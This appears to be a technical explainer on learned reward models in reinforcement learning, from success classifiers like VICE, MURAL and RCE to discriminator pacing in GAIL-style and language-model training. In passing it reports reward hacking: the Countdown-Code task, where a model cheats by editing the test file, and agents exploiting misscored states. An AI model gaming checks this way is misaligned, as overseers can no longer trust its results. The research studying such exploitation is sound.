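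Flow-matching models, which appeared earlier as image generators, can also provide a reward without a classifier. A model trained on the expert's demonstrations tends to have a lower prediction error on behaviour that resembles them, so the designer can use the negative of this error as the reward. As with NEAR, the quality of the reward depends on having enough demonstrations to model the expert's behaviour well.

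## Rewards from examples of success, and the use of uncertainty

A success classifier learns from examples of a completed task, such as images of an open drawer. These examples don't show how to reach the goal, yet the classifier has to guide an agent that starts far from it.

Examples of success can be easy to make. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) made examples of a cleared table for a simulated robot arm by deleting the object from the scene and putting the gripper in a random position.

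### The VICE training loop

A classifier also needs examples of failure. The simplest source is a policy that acts at random, but a trained agent will reach states that a random policy never visits, and the classifier may wrongly give some of them high scores. Variational inverse control with events (VICE), the method that Fu and colleagues proposed in 2018, takes its failures from the agent's own experience:

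1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to separate the user's success examples (label 1) from the visited states (label 0).
3. Update the policy with the classifier's score as the reward, and repeat.

This is the same loop as GAIL, with success states in place of demonstrations. If the agent finds a state with an undeserved high score, the next round labels that state as a failure and its score drops.

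VICE also lets the designer choose how to combine the success probabilities of different steps. Under the ALL objective, the agent maximises the probability that every step is a success, and under ANY, the probability that at least one is. Suppose one attempt has success probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 at its three steps, and another has 0.5 at each step. The second scores higher under ALL (0.125 against 0.009), but the first scores higher under ANY (0.919 against 0.875) because it is more likely to reach the goal at least once.

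Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier trained on success examples and states from a random policy, and with a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the final distance to the goal under ALL, with the spread over five trials in brackets.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.11 (0.01) |
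| Four-legged robot | 500 | 2.71 (0.75) | 0.64 (0.32) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Pushing an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal, so with the fixed classifier it made almost no progress. On the pushing task, VICE clearly beat the true reward, probably because its score began to rise before the object reached the goal region. VICE also appeared to beat the true reward with the four-legged robot, but this is less certain because the trials varied so much. In the maze, the true reward did better.

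### Successful states labelled as failures

VICE labels every visited state as a failure, including those where the agent succeeds. As the agent improves, more of these labels are wrong.

Stanford's *Reward Learning* (2025), a set of course slides, recommends training the classifier on equal numbers of success examples and visited states. With such balanced batches, the score of a successful state stays at or above one half. To see why, let f be the share of visited states that are successes, and suppose they are spread over the possible successes in the same way as the user's examples. A successful state then appears f times as often among the failures as among the examples, so the best classifier gives it

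D = 1/(1 + f).

A success state's score is 1 before the agent has ever succeeded, 0.91 when a tenth of visited states are successes, and 0.5 when all of them are. States that are never successes still score 0, so the ranking stays correct. Without balancing, training on 200 success examples and 10,000 visited states, half of them successes, would lower a success state's score to 200/(200 + 5,000), or 0.04.

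The one-half rule fails if the agent keeps reaching the same success. Suppose the examples cover ten outcomes equally, and half of the states the agent visits are one of those outcomes. That outcome makes up 10 per cent of the examples and 50 per cent of the visited states, so its score is 0.1/0.6 = 0.17, while the nine outcomes the agent hasn't reached still score 1. Eysenbach and colleagues saw this effect in a navigation task with two groups of success examples. When they trained on a fixed dataset, the agent went straight to the nearer group. When they regularly added data from the current policy, it visited both. Lowering the score of a repeated success helps if the user wants variety, but otherwise it draws the agent away from a solution that works.

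Another option is PUGAIL's loss, which Orsini and colleagues include in their comparison of regularisers. It allows for successes in the agent's data, but the designer has to guess what fraction of that data is successes, and the true fraction changes as the agent improves.

The course slides also include a robot experiment that used this kind of classifier. The researchers collected 50 demonstrations, used the final states as success examples, and stored the demonstrations as training data for the agent. A policy that copied the demonstrations succeeded 26 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent after reinforcement learning on the classifier's score. Regularising the classifier was important, according to the slides.

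### Asking the user for labels

A person can also correct the labels during training. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the robot regularly shows the user one camera image and asks whether it shows a success. The image then goes into the classifier's training set with the user's answer as its label.

Such questions are usually about the state where the classifier is least certain, but this worked poorly. Singh and colleagues instead asked about the state with the highest score since the last question. The agent seeks out high scores, so the most harmful errors are failures to which the classifier gives high scores. Uncertainty about a state that the agent has no reason to visit matters much less.

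Real robots learned to push a mug onto a coaster, put a book on a shelf and drape a cloth over an object within one to four hours of practice, with 25 to 75 questions per run. VICE had usually needed about 50,000 success examples for tasks with images.

### Misleading rewards in a maze

Correct labels don't help an agent that hasn't yet succeeded. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a maze in which the agent starts in the top left corner and must follow a zigzag path to the bottom right. At first, every state the agent visits is correctly labelled a failure. A classifier trained until its loss stops falling gives all these states a score near 0, so the agent receives the flat reward described in earlier sections.

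Weight decay or stopping the training early makes the score rise gradually towards the goal, but in a maze this leads the agent the wrong way. *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021), a Robohub article by the same researchers, explains that the classifier then gives a high score to states just across the last wall from the goal, because their coordinates are close to the goal's. The agent goes to those states and stays there, although it would first have to move away from the goal to reach it.

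### Conditional normalised maximum likelihood

MURAL replaces the ordinary classifier with one that accounts for how little data it has about a state. The underlying method, conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML), tests how easily the classifier could accept either label. To find the reward for a state s:

1. Take a dataset with equal numbers of success examples (label 1) and visited states (label 0).
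2. Add s to it with label 1, retrain the classifier fully, and record the probability p₁ it now gives to s being a success.
3. Add s to the original dataset with label 0 instead, retrain, and record the probability q₀ it now gives to s being a failure.
4. Divide by the sum, so that the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1:

reward = p₁/(p₁ + q₀).

If s is unlike anything in the data, the classifier can fit either label almost perfectly, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the reward is close to 1/2. If s lies among hundreds of visited states, one added success label barely changes the classifier, so the reward stays low. For example, with p₁ = 0.05 and q₀ = 0.99, the reward is 0.048.

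The result is exact when the classifier has a separate parameter for each state and so can't generalise between them. Suppose s appears G times among the success examples and N times among the visited states. The best fit to any set of labels is the share of successes. Adding s as a success gives p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1), and adding it as a failure gives q₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The denominators cancel in step 4, which leaves

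reward = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

| State | G | N | Ordinary classifier | CNML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the data | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 1/2 |
| Visited 8 times, never a success | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1/10 |
| Visited 98 times, never a success | 0 | 98 | 0 | 1/100 |
| Success example, not yet visited | 8 | 0 | 1 | 9/10 |
| Success example, visited equally often | 8 | 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An ordinary classifier gives the same score to a state visited 8 times and one visited 98 times, whereas CNML gives the less visited state ten times as much reward. The agent therefore has a reason to leave familiar states even if it has never succeeded. This is a form of count-based exploration, in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching rarely visited states.

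The last row shows a weakness of counting alone. Once the agent has visited a success state as often as that state appears in the examples, the state earns a reward of 1/2, no more than a state missing from the data. Counting alone would therefore keep drawing the agent to new states, and a large environment always has more of them.

A neural network changes this because it generalises from each state to similar ones. An unvisited state surrounded by failures gets a reward below 1/2, and one near the success examples gets a reward above 1/2. In the maze, states across the last wall from the goal may have a high reward at first. But the more often the agent visits them, the harder it is for the network to fit a success label there, so their reward falls and the agent moves on.

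### Meta-learning as a shortcut

CNML is far too slow to use directly because it retrains a network twice for every state it scores. On Li and colleagues' hardware, the retraining took 15 to 21 seconds per state. In the maze, training on 1,000 steps of experience would have taken over four hours, compared with 24 seconds for an ordinary classifier.

Li and colleagues solved this with meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. They took n states from the data and created two tasks for each, one that adds the state as a success and one that adds it as a failure. They then searched for starting parameters from which a single gradient step would come close to the fully retrained network on any of these 2n tasks. To score a new state, the algorithm takes one gradient step for each label and combines the two probabilities as before.

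This cut the time to about 0.009 seconds per state, and training on 1,000 steps in the maze took 39 seconds. Across all tasks, training took 1.4 to 2 times as long as with an ordinary classifier.

Two further changes made the single step more accurate. First, Li and colleagues put the added state in every training batch and reduced its weight to compensate, because the dataset can contain about 2,000 states and most small batches would otherwise omit it. Second, they gave more weight to states close to the added one, with a distance setting that they tuned for each task. This assumes that states with similar coordinates tend to have similar chances of success, the same assumption that causes an ordinary regularised classifier to make errors in the maze.

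### Experiments with MURAL

Li and colleagues tested MURAL on seven simulated tasks with 150 success examples each. Two were mazes, one zigzag and one spiral. In three, a robot arm had to push a puck, lift a ball to a point high above the table, or open a door 45 degrees. In the other two, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze and a robotic hand had to reposition an object.

They compared MURAL with four kinds of method:

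- VICE, alone or with a bonus for new states;
- exploration methods that seek new states without using the success examples;
- dynamical distance learning, which estimates how many steps separate two states;
- soft actor-critic, rewarded either only for success or by straight-line distance to the goal.

MURAL learned to solve all seven tasks, usually faster and more reliably than the other methods. It matched or beat the straight-line distance reward. In the ball-lifting task, its reward rose smoothly towards the target height even before the robot had lifted the ball that far. The ordinary classifier had a sharp boundary instead.

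When the researchers removed meta-learning, a single gradient step was a poor substitute for retraining, and performance fell sharply. Performance was also poor when they removed the success examples from the CNML dataset and added the CNML reward to that of an ordinary classifier, so a bonus for new states can't explain MURAL's results by itself. In one maze, MURAL had visited only about 70 per cent of the states by the end of training.

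In a third test, the researchers divided the zigzag maze into a 16 by 16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that neighbouring states no longer looked similar. VICE failed, but MURAL still solved the maze in most runs, as the formula for separate states suggests it should, though less effectively than in the original maze.

Exploration can also lead the agent away from the user's examples. In a two-sided maze, all the examples were on the left, but the right side contained hidden rewards that were closer to the start. MURAL found them and then concentrated on that side. The researchers present this as an advantage, which it is if the examples are incomplete, but it would be a fault if the user had left out the right side on purpose.

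All seven tasks ran in simulation and used measurements such as positions and joint angles instead of images. For the robotic hand, the researchers removed irrelevant inputs by giving the classifier only the object's position. The results don't show whether CNML can give useful rewards from camera images, where almost every new view differs from the old ones.

### Recursive classification of examples

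Eysenbach and colleagues use no separate reward. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether action a in state s will lead to success later. The policy chooses actions with a high C, so the classifier serves as the critic.

The method works with the ratio R = C/(1 − C), which equals the discounted probability of future success. It satisfies

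R(s, a) = (1 − γ) × P(success in s) + γ × (average R at the next step).

This is the usual equation for an action value, with the probability of success in place of the reward. If an agent will reach a lasting success in k steps, R = γ^k. With γ = 0.99, R is 0.90 at 10 steps from the goal and 0.37 at 100. A state just across a wall from the goal but 100 steps away by the real path therefore gets a low value, even if its coordinates are close to the goal's.

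Training C doesn't require knowing the probability of success in each state. Success examples get the label 1 and a weight of 1 − γ. Every other recorded step gets a label based on the classifier's own prediction for the next step. If w is the value of R at that next step, the label is γw/(1 + γw) and the weight is 1 + γw. For example, if C = 0.2 at the next step, w is 0.25 and the label is 0.198. Repeated updates spread predictions of success backwards from the examples, one step at a time.

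RCE needs an assumption about where the examples came from. Suppose a person tries to put objects on a high shelf 90 times and succeeds 10 times, then tries a low shelf 10 times and always succeeds. The examples contain 10 successes on each shelf, although the chance of success was 11 per cent for the high shelf and 100 per cent for the low one. RCE assumes that the user visited states as often as they occur in the agent's data. VICE implicitly makes a similar assumption. RCE still worked in experiments that violated the assumption.

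With 200 success examples per task, RCE outperformed VICE and five other methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks. It learned to hammer a nail and to move an object between bins, two tasks on which no other method made progress. The version of VICE tested had no gradient penalty, which may have hurt its performance, but discriminator-actor-critic had one and also failed on these tasks. Twenty examples were enough for RCE to learn to push a puck, and one was enough for it to learn to open a drawer.

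RCE's predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often the agent succeeded. RCE also performed poorly on harder tasks when learning from images, as did the methods it was compared with. Eysenbach and colleagues didn't test it against MURAL, which came out the same year. The two methods address different problems, since RCE has no bonus for new states and MURAL still needs a separate critic to connect its reward to earlier actions.

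### Success classifiers in current robotics

Robot-learning papers from 2026 mostly use simpler classifiers than MURAL or RCE. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that most systems still rely on a single success signal at the end of a task.

*WoVR+* (2026) trains a small image network for each task on recordings of successes and failures. Frames from the first success onwards get the label 1. Earlier frames, and all frames from failed attempts, get the label 0. Successes are rarer, so training samples them more often. The classifier then stays fixed during reinforcement learning. This keeps the agent's later successes from being labelled as failures, but it also means the classifier isn't corrected when the agent finds new mistakes to exploit. *PAKT* also uses a separate classifier for each task, because success looks so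 different from one task to the next.

Some success detectors don't need a classifier trained on examples of the finished task. For one of its tasks, *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) counts an attempt as successful when the gripper is closed and an object detector has found the object several times in a row.

When successes are rare, even an accurate classifier can reward more failures than successes. In *GroundedDream* (2026), a policy practises in a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show, and a classifier rewards attempts it judges successful at the end. On 500 simulator videos, the classifier was right 93.6 per cent of the time. It recognised 268 of 276 successes but also accepted 24 of 224 failures. If a policy succeeded in only 5 per cent of its attempts and the error rates stayed the same, about two thirds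 of the rewarded attempts would be failures.

General vision-language models could remove the need for a separate classifier for each task. *RoboReward* (2026) fine-tuned such a model with 8 billion parameters, and the result judged robot videos more accurately than the 21 other models it was compared with. Better accuracy led to better reinforcement learning in simulation and on real robots. *RoboJev* (2026), an open model, reaches a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 95.2 per cent on new recordings from one type of robot arm. Its developers haven't yet used it as a reward.

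### Progress rewards

A progress reward estimates how much of a task is complete, so it can distinguish between two failed attempts. *TOPReward* (2026) obtains one without training on robot data, by using the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the answer "true" when asked whether the task is complete. *SOLE-R1* (2026) trains robots with a video-language model as the only source of reward and uses true success only to evaluate them.

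Adding progress to a success reward can make the agent hover near the goal, as described earlier for positive rewards. *Robometer* (2026) prevents this by subtracting 1 from the progress score at every step except a successful one. An agent that stays at 90 per cent progress then gets −0.1 per step, while one that finishes can get up to 1. But the reward model is also used to detect when the task is finished, so a false detection rewards the agent and ends the attempt. In *Robometer*'s tests in cluttered scenes, RoboReward's model often gave the highest score when the robot handled the wrong object.

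Many progress models learn from the order of frames in successful demonstrations and assume that later frames are closer to completion. Zhang and colleagues point out that real progress is uneven. A robot may spend half of a demonstration aligning a part and then finish in a second. A single image can also be ambiguous, since picking up the first of several objects can look the same as picking up the second. Training on reversed, shortened or failed attempts makes it harder for a model to treat elapsed time as progress, but unrealistic failures can introduce errors that an agent could exploit.

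The survey sorts current progress rewards into four groups: scores from unmodified general models, models trained on time order or comparisons, models fine-tuned to follow instructions about progress, and rewards written as programs. Unlike MURAL, none of them rewards an agent for reaching states with an uncertain outcome. One likely reason is that many robots now start from demonstrations or pretrained policies that already succeed sometimes, so they depend less on exploration. The survey treats uncertainty mainly as a reason to withhold a score. For instance, if the robot's arm blocks the camera, a reliable model should detect that progress can't be judged.

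## Training the classifier and the agent at the right pace

A behaviour's correct score depends on how often the agent currently shows it, so the scores the discriminator should give change as the agent trains. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, while the agent goes left in only 10 per cent of its attempts. The best discriminator, D* = p_expert/(p_expert + p_agent), gives 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for left and 0.5/1.4 = 0.36 for right, so the agent learns to go left more often. Once it goes left half the time, both scores should be 0.5. But if the discriminator hasn't been updated, its scores are still 0.83 and 0.36, and the agent continues until it almost always goes left. The discriminator's next update then scores right higher than left, and the agent shifts back towards the right.

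A discriminator that falls behind the agent scores new behaviour unreliably, so the agent can earn reward for mistakes that no training example has covered. If the discriminator gets too far ahead, it separates agent from expert perfectly and its score saturates. Designers control the pace through warm-up, the ratio of discriminator to agent updates, learning rates, replay of old samples, early stopping and reward clipping. They can't judge these settings by the average reward alone, because its meaning changes with every discriminator update, so they also need an independent measure of performance, such as accuracy on a small set of test questions.

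### Warm-up

A warm-up trains the discriminator alone before the agent starts to learn. It matters most if the agent already performs well, because random scores from an untrained discriminator can undo its skills. Orsini and colleagues first trained some agents to copy the expert's actions. Performance usually fell quickly once these agents began to learn from an untrained discriminator and critic, and the pretraining brought little overall gain.

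Language models start with useful skills, so several methods for training them include a warm-up. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used 20 warm-up steps, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) used 250.

The warm-up is too short if the agent's true performance drops during its first updates. It is too long if the discriminator scores nearly all the agent's attempts close to 0 before the agent has started to learn.

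### Update ratio and learning rates

Fanconi and colleagues made three discriminator updates for each policy update. They argue that a single update leaves the discriminator undertrained, which makes the reward noisy and easy to exploit. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) instead recommends training the policy about three times as fast as the discriminator. A fast discriminator may do more harm in that method, because the policy learns from the discriminator's gradient, which vanishes when the discriminator saturates. Orsini and colleagues mostly used equal numbers of updates, but doubling the discriminator's updates helped slightly on the robot-hand tasks.

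The pace depends on the learning rate as well as the ratio of updates, because the learning rate sets how far each update moves the network. With the Adam optimiser, each update moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate, so multiplying each network's number of updates by its learning rate gives a rough comparison. By this measure, Fanconi and colleagues' discriminator moved six times as fast as their policy, while Damani and colleagues' discriminator moved no faster than theirs. The best unregularised discriminators in Orsini and colleagues' robot experiments were far slower still, as described earlier. Because the range is so wide, a ratio that works in one setting is a poor guide to another.

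The most useful measurement is the discriminator's accuracy on fresh attempts before it trains on them. Accuracy stuck near 50 per cent can mean that the discriminator is learning too slowly, and a quick return to almost 100 per cent can mean that it is learning too fast, though both can also indicate a problem with its capacity. The designer can also score the same stored attempts after each update. If their ranking keeps changing, the discriminator's learning rate is probably too high.

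Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, smoothed the reward by keeping two copies of the discriminator. One copy trained normally. The other supplied the reward, and its weights moved 0.5 per cent of the way towards the first copy's at each step. The second copy takes about 138 steps to close half of any gap, so this method steadies the reward but adds a delay like the one in the left-right example.

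### Replay of old samples

A discriminator that trains only on the agent's latest attempts can stop recognizing earlier ones, and the agent can then return to an old mistake and earn reward for it again. Replay prevents this by mixing stored attempts into the discriminator's training data. Orsini and colleagues got the best results with the largest replay buffers they tried.

Replay also biases the score, because the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of old and new behaviour. In the left-right example, suppose the agent now goes left half the time but did so in only 10 per cent of its stored attempts. Both scores should now be 0.5, but if the discriminator's data on the agent comes entirely from the store, they remain 0.83 for left and 0.36 for right. If half of that data is new, they are 0.63 and 0.42, so the agent still overshoots, but by less. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial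 Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes the same general point about language models, that the reward depends on which of the model's answers the discriminator trains on.

The designer can check the setting by measuring the discriminator's accuracy separately on new and stored attempts. Falling accuracy on stored attempts means the discriminator is forgetting. If accuracy is high on stored attempts but stays low on new ones while the agent performs badly, that suggests too much replay.

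### Early stopping

Early stopping here means skipping discriminator updates while its accuracy is above a threshold. Damani and colleagues set the threshold at 80 per cent, and Bou and colleagues at 75 per cent for most tasks. This keeps the discriminator from saturating, but the agent trains on a fixed reward during each pause and may learn to exploit it. Bou and colleagues therefore allowed at most 50 skipped updates in a row for most tasks. If the reward rises during pauses but true performance doesn't, the pauses are too long. The threshold can also be too low, which may have happened in the Klask experiment, where the discriminator's scores barely varied.

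A classifier that never updates can keep rewarding an agent even as its outputs narrow to one topic, as happened in one of Bou and colleagues' experiments. A language model had to write research abstracts and learn from the reward alone that they should be biomedical. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed judge, the reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept training, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and remained varied. The lack of updates may not be the only cause of the narrowing, because the fixed judge also never trained on the reference abstracts and gave only a pass or fail.

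### Clipping

Clipping limits the reward to a fixed range, so a few extreme scores can't dominate an update. It makes the most sense for unbounded rewards such as the logit. Fanconi and colleagues compared five clipping ranges with no clipping on school mathematics questions. Accuracy varied between 52 and 58 per cent without a clear pattern, and training without clipping tied for the best result. Their algorithm already divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers, which may explain why clipping made little difference.

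The designer can check what share of rewards lies at either limit of the range. With a range of −1 to 1, for example, all answers with D above 0.73 get the same reward, as do all those below 0.27. If most answers to a question reach the same limit, the range is too narrow.

### Why GAIL oscillates

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, analysed GAIL's training loop with control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system towards a target. The target is a policy identical to the expert's and a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere. They treated training as a continuous process, in which the discriminator's output for each state-action pair changes at the rate

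p_expert/D − p_agent/(1 − D),

and the policy raises the probability of each action in proportion to its advantage.

Training can settle only at an equilibrium, where neither the policy nor the discriminator changes any more. GAIL adds a small bonus for entropy, or randomness, to keep the policy exploring. At the target, where the policy matches the expert's, the discriminator stops changing and D is 1/2 everywhere, so all actions earn the same reward. Only the bonus still affects the policy, and it pushes the policy away from the expert's. Plain GAIL therefore can't settle at the target, even with unlimited data and capacity.

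This explains why GAIL misses the target slightly, but not why it swings back and forth. The cause of the swings is visible in Luo and colleagues' simplified version, in which each episode lasts one step. Take a single state in which the expert chooses an action with probability E, and leave out the entropy bonus and the constant part of the reward. Let d be the difference between D and 1/2, and e the difference between the agent's probability for the action and E. Close to the target,

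rate of change of d = −(8E + k)d − 2e,

rate of change of e = 2d,

where k is 0 for plain GAIL. If the agent chooses the action too often, e is positive and D falls. The agent then chooses the action less often, but D is still below 1/2 when e reaches zero, so the agent overshoots. Only the term with 8E + k damps these swings. For an action that the expert takes 1 per cent of the time, each swing in plain GAIL is only 12 per cent smaller than the one a full cycle earlier.

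C-GAIL increases the damping by adding a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

(k/2) × (D − 1/2)².

With k = 1, the swings in this example shrink by 83 per cent per cycle. The penalty also allows larger updates. If both networks update simultaneously in steps of a fixed size, the swings grow at learning rates above 0.02 without the penalty and above 0.27 with k = 1. Too large a penalty slows learning, because D stays so close to 1/2 that the agent's rewards hardly differ. At k = 100, deviations die out no faster than in plain GAIL.

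Luo and colleagues proved that the simplified system converges to the target from any nearby starting point if the policy's loss also includes a correction. But this correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which the algorithm doesn't have. The practical version changes only the discriminator's loss, so the proof doesn't apply to it and the entropy bonus still pushes the policy off target. The version's benefit probably comes from damping. The penalty doesn't always prevent saturation. For behaviour that only the agent shows, the best D is still 0 at k = 1, though it rises to about 0.35 at k = 10.

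### Experiments with C-GAIL

Luo and colleagues added the penalty to discriminator-actor-critic and trained it on four demonstrations per task, with five runs each.

| Task | Updates to reach 95% of maximum return, without → with penalty | Final return without penalty | Final return with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 920,000 → 340,000 | 3,268 ± 1,301 | 4,239 ± 43 |
| HalfCheetah | 130,000 → 80,000 | 5,097 ± 63 | 5,102 ± 6 |
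| Hopper | 510,000 → 60,000 | 3,521 ± 37 | 3,586 ± 9 |
| Reacher | 20,000 → 10,000 | −10.6 ± 5.6 | −8.6 ± 1.5 |
| Walker2d | 430,000 → 410,000 | 4,559 ± 303 | 5,913 ± 147 |

The penalty reduced the variation between runs on every task. By the end of training, it had also more than halved the Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visited and those the expert visited. With GAIL's original algorithm, values of k from 0.1 to 10 all gave faster and steadier learning. In video games, the penalty raised GAIL's score on Q*bert from −7 to 429 (the expert scored 599) but slightly lowered it on Seaquest.

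Imitating the expert more closely can lower an agent's score. When Luo and colleagues added the penalty to DiffAIL, its score on Ant fell from 5,143 to 4,207, almost exactly the expert's 4,228.

Near D = 1/2, the penalty is almost identical to the entropy bonus that Orsini and colleagues tested on the discriminator's output. Their best weight for the bonus corresponds to k = 0.12, and the bonus worked best with a discriminator learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Luo and colleagues started from a rate of 10⁻³, so the penalty may have partly compensated for a discriminator that learned too fast.

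### Combining a verifier with a discriminator

A verifier can check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether a programmer would want to read it. Damani and colleagues' method, VARL, multiplies the verifier's verdict by the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the answer:

reward = verdict (0 or 1) × D.

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however human it looks. If the reward used the logit of D instead of D, a correct answer with D = 0.2 would get −1.39, which is less than a wrong answer gets.

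VARL trains its discriminator only on answers that pass the verifier, since the discriminator's score doesn't affect the reward for other answers. Otherwise the discriminator could spend its capacity on recognising obvious errors. Half of the model's answers in the discriminator's training data are recent, and the other half are a random sample of all earlier passing answers. Pace is especially important in VARL because a saturated discriminator also suppresses the verifier's signal. If D is 0.001 for every correct answer, a correct answer earns only 0.001 more than a wrong one. VARL doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, which would scale this difference back up.

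Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

- **Bug fixing.** Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent, about the same as with the verifier alone. The model trained with only the verifier tended to rewrite whole programs, whereas VARL's fixes were about as small as human ones.
- **Story writing.** A language model that compared each story with a human one served as the verifier. In a test with a stronger judge, the share of wins rose from 2 to 22 per cent. Training on the verifier alone gave a slightly higher share, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of human stories.
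- **Countdown-Code.** The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can cheat by editing the test file. True accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent, and the cheating rate was about 1 per cent. With the verifier alone, it exceeded 96 per cent, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In Countdown-Code, cheating briefly increased around step 30 and then almost disappeared, and the formula for D* suggests why. About 10 per cent of the demonstrations contained cheating. If 96 per cent of the model's passing answers also contained cheating, the best discriminator would give cheating a score of 0.1/1.06 = 0.09 and honest answers 0.9/0.94 = 0.96. The protection against cheating therefore depends on cheating being rarer in the demonstrations than in the model's answers.

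The discriminator's input also affected stability. When it received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Replacing the stories with short descriptions of their plot, style and tone made training steadier. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced the instability of adversarial training but did not eliminate it.

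### Learning rewards for reasoning

Fanconi and colleagues' method, R-AIRL, learns from demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Its discriminator can score every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one, and the reward is the clipped logit.

In the discriminator's training data, a model's answer counts as a positive example if its final result agrees with the expert's, and as a negative one otherwise. Training the discriminator simply to separate the expert's text from the model's would reward style. Expert solutions with deliberate errors provide further negative examples. In a test with a small model, labelling answers by agreement raised accuracy from 31 to 56 per cent, far more than any change in clipping did. For questions with one correct result, checking agreement amounts to using an answer key, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as free of verifiers.

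They trained three language models on each of three datasets covering school mathematics, medicine and general science. Scoring only the last token beat supervised training in seven of the nine cases. The gains were 14 to 16 percentage points in mathematics but under 2 points, and within the margin of error, in the other four cases. Reinforcement learning with a true verifier did better than R-AIRL in all nine cases.

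Scoring every token was less stable than scoring only the last one. With Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 38 per cent in mathematics, compared with 86 per cent for last-token scoring and 70 per cent for supervised training. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator's errors in scoring individual tokens, which make the reward noisier. In some runs, the learned reward rose but accuracy didn't. Using the finished discriminator to choose the best of 16 answers still improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings.

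### Learning from reference answers alone

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, a discriminator without a verifier hardly improved accuracy. Bou and colleagues' method, reinforced adversarial learning (RAL), succeeded with larger discriminators and longer training. Its discriminator, called the judge, is a language model that receives a question and a final answer but no reasoning. The reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the reference set. The table compares RAL with two alternatives, with results in per cent.

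| Task | Verifier reward | RAL, judge the size of the model | RAL, larger judge | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 | 0.5 |
| Countdown-Code | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 | 44.9 |
| Finding a molecule's formula | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 94.5 |

The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, which include partial credit for readable wrong answers. On the first two tasks, RAL's lead over the verifier is within the margin of error, and RAL trained for longer. On Countdown-Code, the larger judge needed about 4,000 steps to overtake the verifier. Damani and colleagues made one pass through 15,000 prompts, or about 117 steps, with a discriminator no larger than the model. Their demonstrations included cheating, while Bou and colleagues used only checked solutions.

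On the chemistry task, RAL learned faster than the verifier-trained model, probably because the judge can give different scores to different wrong answers, while a pass-or-fail verifier gives them all 0. Supervised training did best on this task.

Bou and colleagues also trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants from their titles. When biomedical researchers compared each generated abstract with a real one, they mistook the real one for the generated one 55 per cent of the time, up from 44 per cent before training. Five language models did so 35 per cent of the time, up from at most 4 per cent. During training, the classifier's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell as the model developed features that the classifier missed, then recovered as the classifier learned to detect them. Its accuracy on stored abstracts stayed high, so forgetting didn't cause the drops. The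 comparisons measure only how closely the generated abstracts resemble real ones, and the generated abstracts include invented preliminary findings.

### Update schedules for language models

The three methods settled on different schedules. The RAL column gives the settings for grant abstracts.

| Control | VARL | R-AIRL | RAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 20 steps | 250 steps | Initial period without skipped updates |
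| Discriminator updates per policy update | At most 1 | 3 | At most 1 |
| Learning rate, discriminator | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learning rate, policy | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replay | Half recent, half from all earlier steps | Last 50 batches | One third from the last 500 batches |
| Accuracy that stops updates | 80% | None | 75% |
| Reward | Verdict × D | Clipped logit | D |

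All three methods use replay, and the two that use D as the reward also skip updates when the discriminator becomes too accurate. R-AIRL can train its discriminator faster partly because its labels depend on the final answer, so the discriminator can't succeed just by recognising the model's style. The methods differ in too many other ways to tell from the table which schedule is best.

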